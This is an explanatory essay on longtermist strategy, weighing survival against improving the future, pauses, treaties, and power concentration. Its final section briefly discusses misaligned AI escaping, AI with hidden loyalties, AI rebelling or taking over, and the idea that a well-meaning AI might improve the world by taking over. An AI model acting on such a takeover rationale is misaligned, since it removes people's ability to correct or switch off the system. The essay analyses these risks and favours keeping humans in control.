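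*No Easy Eutopia* may even support the critic's view. If most of the achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures, a lock-in that pushes us out of that range could easily lose nearly all of that value. The case for working on the quality of the future would then be strong, but much of that work would amount to reducing existential risk. This support is limited, though, because the critic measures losses against the future we would otherwise have had. If we were heading for 8% of the value of the best possible future, a treaty that left us with 4% would lose half of what we were likely to get, which is a huge loss but less than 90%.

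The weaker claim is also about harms, so it has little bearing on improvements. A civilisation heading for 8% of the value of the best future might reach 12% through better bargaining or a fairer division of space. That would make its future 50% better, but both futures fall so far short of the best that someone using Ord's definition might call either an existential catastrophe. The improvement then wouldn't count under a rule that only counts catastrophes avoided. Similarly, if a loss has to exceed 90% to count, reducing a loss from 91% to 89% prevents an existential catastrophe, while reducing one from 89% to 10% doesn't.

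So trajectory change does add something to the concept of existential risk, but how much depends on how common moderate lock-ins and achievable moderate improvements are. Neither the weaker Dichotomy nor the arguments against the stronger one settle that.

Maxipok may still have a practical advantage. The United States, China and Russia could agree not to destroy the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures should last. A group that set out to improve the future by its own standards might frighten everyone who disagreed with it. But people who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer paper, points out that people who want to reduce existential risk can't agree whether to slow AI down or to press on and try to solve alignment before someone less careful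 builds advanced AI. And some ways of improving the future don't require agreement about values. For example, rival countries could put an expiry date on a space treaty because each feared being stuck with the other's terms.

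## What follows for longtermist priorities

A donor who cares about the far future has to decide how much to spend on making sure there is one and how much on making it better. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, turn MacAskill's distinction between Surviving and Flourishing into a very simple model:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the chance that nothing this century makes the future almost worthless, and F is the future's expected value if we survive, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one so good that there is only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a better one.

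A future counts as "almost worthless" only if its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. A permanent dictatorship that kept 4% of the possible value would count as survival, although many people would call it an existential catastrophe. So some work that people usually think of as reducing existential risk is on the Flourishing side of this comparison.

### How much there is to gain

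Suppose that the chance of survival (S) is 80% and that the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is 10% of the best feasible future. The overall expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Perfect survival would raise that to 10%, while perfect flourishing would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. MacAskill points out that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

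| S | F | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell think the true ratio is around 100. But the ratio only compares the sizes of two problems that nobody can completely solve, and it depends on how good the best feasible future is. Suppose we learn that the best feasible future is twice as good as we thought. F falls from 10% to 5% and the ratio rises from 36 to 76, but a fairer space treaty does exactly as much good as before, so it closes a smaller share of a larger gap.

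A donor needs to know how much of each gap the next million dollars would close. If that money removed 1% of the risk, S would rise from 80% to 80.2%. The same money spent on Flourishing would have to raise F from 10% to 10.025% to do as much good. We have no way of measuring whether anyone has achieved even this seemingly small increase.

The comparison also depends on F being low. Someone who accepts Dichotomy might expect surviving civilisations to achieve 90% of the best feasible value. The ratio would then be about 0.44, and survival would be the bigger problem.

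MacAskill and Trammell add that the worlds we save may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If we avert a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world. The expected value of F is then 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average across the two worlds.

If AI software can become vastly more efficient, AI is more dangerous, but a civilisation that survives it can do more good with each computer. MacAskill and Trammell find the first effect stronger but accept that this is debatable. Their example also assumes that avoiding the catastrophe leaves the world as badly run as before. If doing so involved getting rival governments to cooperate, the world might be better run afterwards.

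### Neglect and difficulty

An extra person usually does more good on a problem few others work on, because the easiest opportunities are still available. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. They expect it to stay neglected because people have selfish reasons to prevent extinction, while hardly anyone has a similar personal stake in who owns distant galaxies. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion to them.

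In Tremlett's forum discussion, *Discussion Thread* (2025), one participant objected that nearly every political movement is trying to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will go on working as it has for the past 50 years. Both points seem right. Many people worry about dictatorship, for example, but few of them study how AI could help someone carry out a coup.

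Longtermists have begun to pay more attention to such risks. In a 2026 discussion, they gave several reasons for focusing less on extinction than they used to. AI systems had turned out to understand what people want better than many had feared. Progress was fast but not instantaneous, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control the technology. The US government also seemed less willing to restrain AI companies than they had hoped. But one participant worried that the change was partly fashion, because the turmoil on OpenAI's board had made power struggles vivid, and concentrated power is easier than extinction to discuss with outsiders.

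MacAskill reported a survey in which participants at that February's Existential Security Summit ranked nine areas of work. AI-enabled concentration of power came first, misaligned AI second, biological risks fifth and space governance last. Only 16 people replied, and he warned that they were probably not typical even of attendees. He also estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentration of power.

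The case for Flourishing is weakest on tractability. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning that the same proportional increase in effort would solve that much less of the problem. A single country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules about digital minds or space usually need legislation or a treaty. Companies that profit from owning digital minds may also fight any law that gives those minds rights. Some of the questions may become urgent only when AI is doing most of the world's research, and today's work could be irrelevant by then.

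Against this, MacAskill and Trammell argue that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100. Suppose each doubling of the work on a typical problem solves another 10% of it. One doubling would solve a problem ten times easier, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the work, to get 10% of the way. But this assumes that more work produces progress. If we can't tell whether a reform would help or harm the far future, a thousand times as much work on getting it adopted may achieve nothing.

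They also point out that AI safety looked hopeless a decade ago. They were sceptical of it then, but years of research and new organisations proved them wrong. The precedent is encouraging, but progress was slow, and they accept that superintelligence could arrive before a new field matures. Work on the most neglected questions looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away.

Multiplying MacAskill and Trammell's central guess for scale by their ranges for the other two factors would make Flourishing the higher priority by 10 to 1,000 times. Their whole range for scale gives a ratio from about a fifth to nearly 100,000. They conclude only that the two are at least roughly comparable, which is sensible, because the numbers are too uncertain to justify much more than spending something on each.

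### The case for putting survival first

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the opposing view at length in March 2025, during *Existential Choices Debate Week*. They discussed whether an extra worker or donation does more good by reducing the chance of human extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive.

Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that preventing extinction is a much clearer target than increasing the value of the futures in which we survive. We know the most plausible causes of extinction and at least some ways to avoid them, if only by not causing them ourselves. It's much harder to tell whether a reform would help or harm the futures in which we survive, and there is little evidence about how to guide a civilisation for centuries.

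One commenter replied that we could make the long-run effects predictable by building powerful AI systems with stable, well-understood goals. Davidmanheim answered that this is just the alignment problem, that most people would count solving it as preventing existential risk, and that giving powerful agents simple goals would almost certainly end very badly. Another commenter, Nick Laing, listed movements that had deliberately improved the future, including the abolition of slavery and women's suffrage. These movements worked mostly by changing laws and customs in their own time, which is a good reason to prefer a specific clause in a treaty to a general campaign for better values.

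The debate was confusing because its organisers counted a flourishing civilisation of digital minds as survival. Under that definition, most work to prevent AI takeover looked like work on improving the future, and at least one voter chose to ignore it. MacAskill has since put the chance at below 1% that something this century will permanently prevent life from Earth from spreading to the stars. If takeover counts as extinction, the survival side has a much larger risk to work on. MacAskill also thinks it more than 50% likely that some event will meaningfully change the long-term value of Earth's civilisation, though he accepts that a predictable change is less likely.

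Moral disagreement is another reason to concentrate on survival. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) suggested asking whether any way of improving the future has as much moral support as preventing extinction. Tremlett didn't know of one, and noted that a future that would have seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad today.

But preventing extinction isn't neutral either. Several people in Tremlett's discussion expected the far future to contain more suffering than happiness, perhaps because people would treat digital minds as they now treat farmed animals. In their view, preventing extinction could do enormous harm unless someone also improves the future. Another participant replied to Tremlett that if our values are so unreliable, we should also doubt that the future we are saving will be good.

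These objections are much stronger against some kinds of work on Flourishing than others. Trying to make one moral view dominant is risky and invites opposition. Most of the concrete proposals instead aim to make sure that people can correct mistakes later, which requires far less confidence about what is good.

### Delaying irreversible choices

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists a wide range of possible actions and warns that many may prove misguided or harmful. Several would delay events that could commit civilisation to one path. Delay keeps options open while people learn more, but a long delay can be hard to achieve.

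On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

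Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Stronger measures would delay them longer.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
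| --- | --- | --- |
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Waiting 60 days before doing so | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Limiting work on AI capabilities to 15% of computing power | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the figures for waiting periods, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the last estimate. The first paper used the AI Futures Project's model and the second was published with the project, so the figures aren't independent of each other.

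Two or three days won't help a parliament decide what rights digital minds should have. But Anthropic still gets six weeks to protect and align that model, so the delay may be worthwhile for safety even if it barely affects the wider trajectory.

A longer delay improves the trajectory only if people use the time well, but even a small improvement may justify the delay. In the worked example, a year's delay is worthwhile if it leads to decisions that make the future 0.00015% better. This calculation leaves out the people who die while waiting for new cures.

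The bigger danger of slowing down is that someone worse takes the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. The project's plan has them pausing together for a couple of years, which Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares to a fairy tale.

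If the United States slowed down alone, it might lose less of its lead than it fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. This could preserve the American lead for a while, but it wouldn't give the United States the many years that Lifland wants.

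Delay may be easier to arrange in space, because factories and launches are easier to see than changes to software. Forethought suggests agreeing not to claim large amounts of energy or territory there for now. Ord suggests adding a clause to any new space law that makes claims beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Almost nobody has a financial interest in opposing this clause yet. But it would matter most once a country could seize most of the Sun's energy, and that country would have a strong reason to break it.

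### Expiry dates and early agreements

A law with an expiry date lapses unless people renew it, so a mistake doesn't become permanent just because nobody can agree how to correct it. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with temporary agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. Forethought says the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

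However, laws that expire may lead everyone to put heavy resources into gaining influence before each renewal. A government that has become dominant in the meantime could also renew the law on its own terms, or let it lapse and do as it likes. Even a 20-year treaty may not be short, since digital minds that think a thousand times faster than we do would experience it as 20,000 years. Forethought suggests that laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, though whoever controlled the computers might then control when the laws expire.

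Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares them to insurance, which you can't buy after lightning has hit your house. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of ending up with all the world's resources, and each would value a quarter of them half as much as all of them. Each should then prefer any guaranteed share above 25% to the gamble, so half of the resources are left to bargain over. Once one side is 90% likely to win, it will want at least 81%, while the other should accept anything above 1%. That leaves only 18% to bargain over, and nothing once the winner is certain.

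People could also make deals that depend on questions they can't yet answer. One group might want resources mainly if digital minds can suffer, and another mainly if they can't. Each could promise the other a larger share in the case it cares about less, and let an AI system that both trust determine whether digital minds can suffer.

These deals would be hard to enforce. Courts usually won't enforce this kind of contract over future income, and no court can compel a superpower. Countries would need a way to verify and enforce a deal, perhaps the treaty-enforcing AI that MacAskill describes. People could also sign away too much before they understood what they were giving up, so finm suggests limits on how much anyone can stake and a way to cancel deals that were clearly misconceived.

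In the comments, one critic preferred a single AI system that gave both countries' values some weight, because dividing the universe between two powers could lead to threats and wars. Another said that if the two countries could cooperate this well, they should agree not to build superintelligence until they knew how to do it safely. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and letting wiser people fill in the details later. That would reduce the danger of signing bad terms but leave more for the eventual winner to dispute.

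Expiry dates weaken early deals to share power, because such a deal is valuable to the loser only if it still binds the winner after the contest is over. If it expires after 20 years, the winner may wait until then. A sensible treaty might therefore make each side's basic security permanent and put an expiry date on everything else, such as how to divide the galaxy and what rights digital minds have. It would also need to protect countries and future minds that were not part of the negotiations, since two powers could make a deal that benefited both of them but harmed everyone else.

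### Spreading power

If several groups hold power, no single group can impose its mistakes on everyone. Forethought suggests buying military AI from more than one supplier, having several branches of government oversee it, and requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. America's allies could also build more of the world's advanced chips and data centres, which would give them bargaining power if one American project pulled far ahead.

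Testing AI for hidden loyalties is fairly cheap and would be worthwhile even if power never became very concentrated. Building up several countries' AI industries is expensive and gives more people the means to build something dangerous. It could also intensify an AI race and prolong the kind of competition that erodes what people value.

There is an interesting mathematical argument for the opposite approach. Suppose the value of the future is the product of how well civilisation does on five separate questions, each scored between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. If different people decide each question independently, the average score is a half and the expected value of the future is

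(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

If one person decides all five and does equally well on each, the expected value is 1/6, or about 17%. One bad answer can ruin everything, so it's better for the good answers to occur together.

Forethought finds this argument intriguing but is wary of it, because centralised power has a terrible record. The argument also depends on assuming that the sole ruler is as good as the average decision-maker. If the ruler's scores are 30% lower on every question, the expected value falls below 3% and the advantage disappears. Someone who has fought their way to absolute power could easily be that much worse than average. The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

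### Viatopia and the long reflection

Many of these proposals fit a broader aim that MacAskill calls viatopia, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. People can aim for viatopia without yet knowing what the best future looks like. MacAskill thinks a society in this state would probably face very low existential risk, leave room for many moral views, keep many possible futures open, and make major decisions carefully.

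The long reflection that Ord describes in *The Precipice* is similar to viatopia. Humanity would first reduce existential risk and keep it low, then take the time it needed to work out what future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. The long reflection is a stage in history with a particular purpose, whereas viatopia is a condition a society could be in while it pursued other goals. A society in the middle of a long reflection might be a viatopia, but so might one whose members never agreed about ethics and kept finding good compromises.

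A long reflection sounds almost impossible to arrange, since few governments would agree to delay settling space for centuries. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests starting much smaller. The leading country could pause frontier AI development for a month, and its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and later several more. Or a global convention could have a month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and might decide to make it last only a year while the talks continued. The process might take months or thousands of years.

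This reverses the process by which a regime turns ten secure years into permanent rule, but it's less reliable, because a ruler who gains power usually wants to keep it, while people who pause for a month may get impatient. One commenter pointed out that MacAskill gives no clear reason why each pause should lead to a longer one, and that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could itself gradually become lock-in. Another worried that people who favour rapid progress would oppose even a month-long pause if they knew that supporters hoped to extend it.

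The long reflection and viatopia also need someone to stop ambitious people from making irreversible choices on their own. One government might manage this for a month, but doing it for centuries could take the kind of strong central power that Hanson fears. Short renewable pauses are therefore better than one long pause, provided that renewing them requires broad consent and not just the approval of whoever is in charge.

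### Where safety and a better trajectory conflict

Much of the most useful work serves both aims. Good security makes it harder for a misaligned AI to escape, and for anyone to steal a model and use it to seize power. Tests for hidden loyalties could reveal whether an AI is secretly pursuing its own goals or those of a plotter. Preventing pandemics that kill billions but not everyone also matters beyond the immediate deaths. Forethought argues that such a disaster could destroy existing democracies and leave people less trusting and cooperative, and it is far more likely than a pandemic that causes extinction.

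The aims of preventing AI misalignment and preventing a few people from seizing power conflict over who should build superintelligence. A single project wouldn't have to race, so it could take more care, but its leaders might end up controlling the world. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies, or a single country with power spread among several companies and institutions. Either arrangement may be harder to run safely, so the choice depends on whether misaligned AI or ambitious people are the greater danger.

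If AI systems could earn money and were treated well, they might have less reason to rebel, and having to pay them would slow the automation of AI research. But property and legal protection could also make it easier for an AI to gain power. This is another reason to start by protecting AI systems from cruelty and leave property and voting rights for later.

Making AI more obedient also involves a tradeoff. A system that always accepts correction is safer if its training has gone wrong, but it may help a bad ruler as readily as a good one. A system with good values of its own might give leaders better advice, and might create a better world if it took over. But Forethought acknowledges that an AI bad enough to take over probably wouldn't have good values, which limits how much this approach can help in the worst cases.

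Forethought worries that people may give helpful, well-aligned AI too little influence over important decisions. *Being Against Handoverism*, by contrast, opposes planning to let AI take charge. It argues that AI companies have no good plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent AI, and that every alternative except not building it is at least as bad. While alignment remains unreliable, letting AI advise on decisions but not make them is the safer way to get some of the benefits Forethought wants. A president's AI adviser could object in the strongest terms to a treaty with no amendment procedure, as long as people made the decision and could still switch the adviser off.
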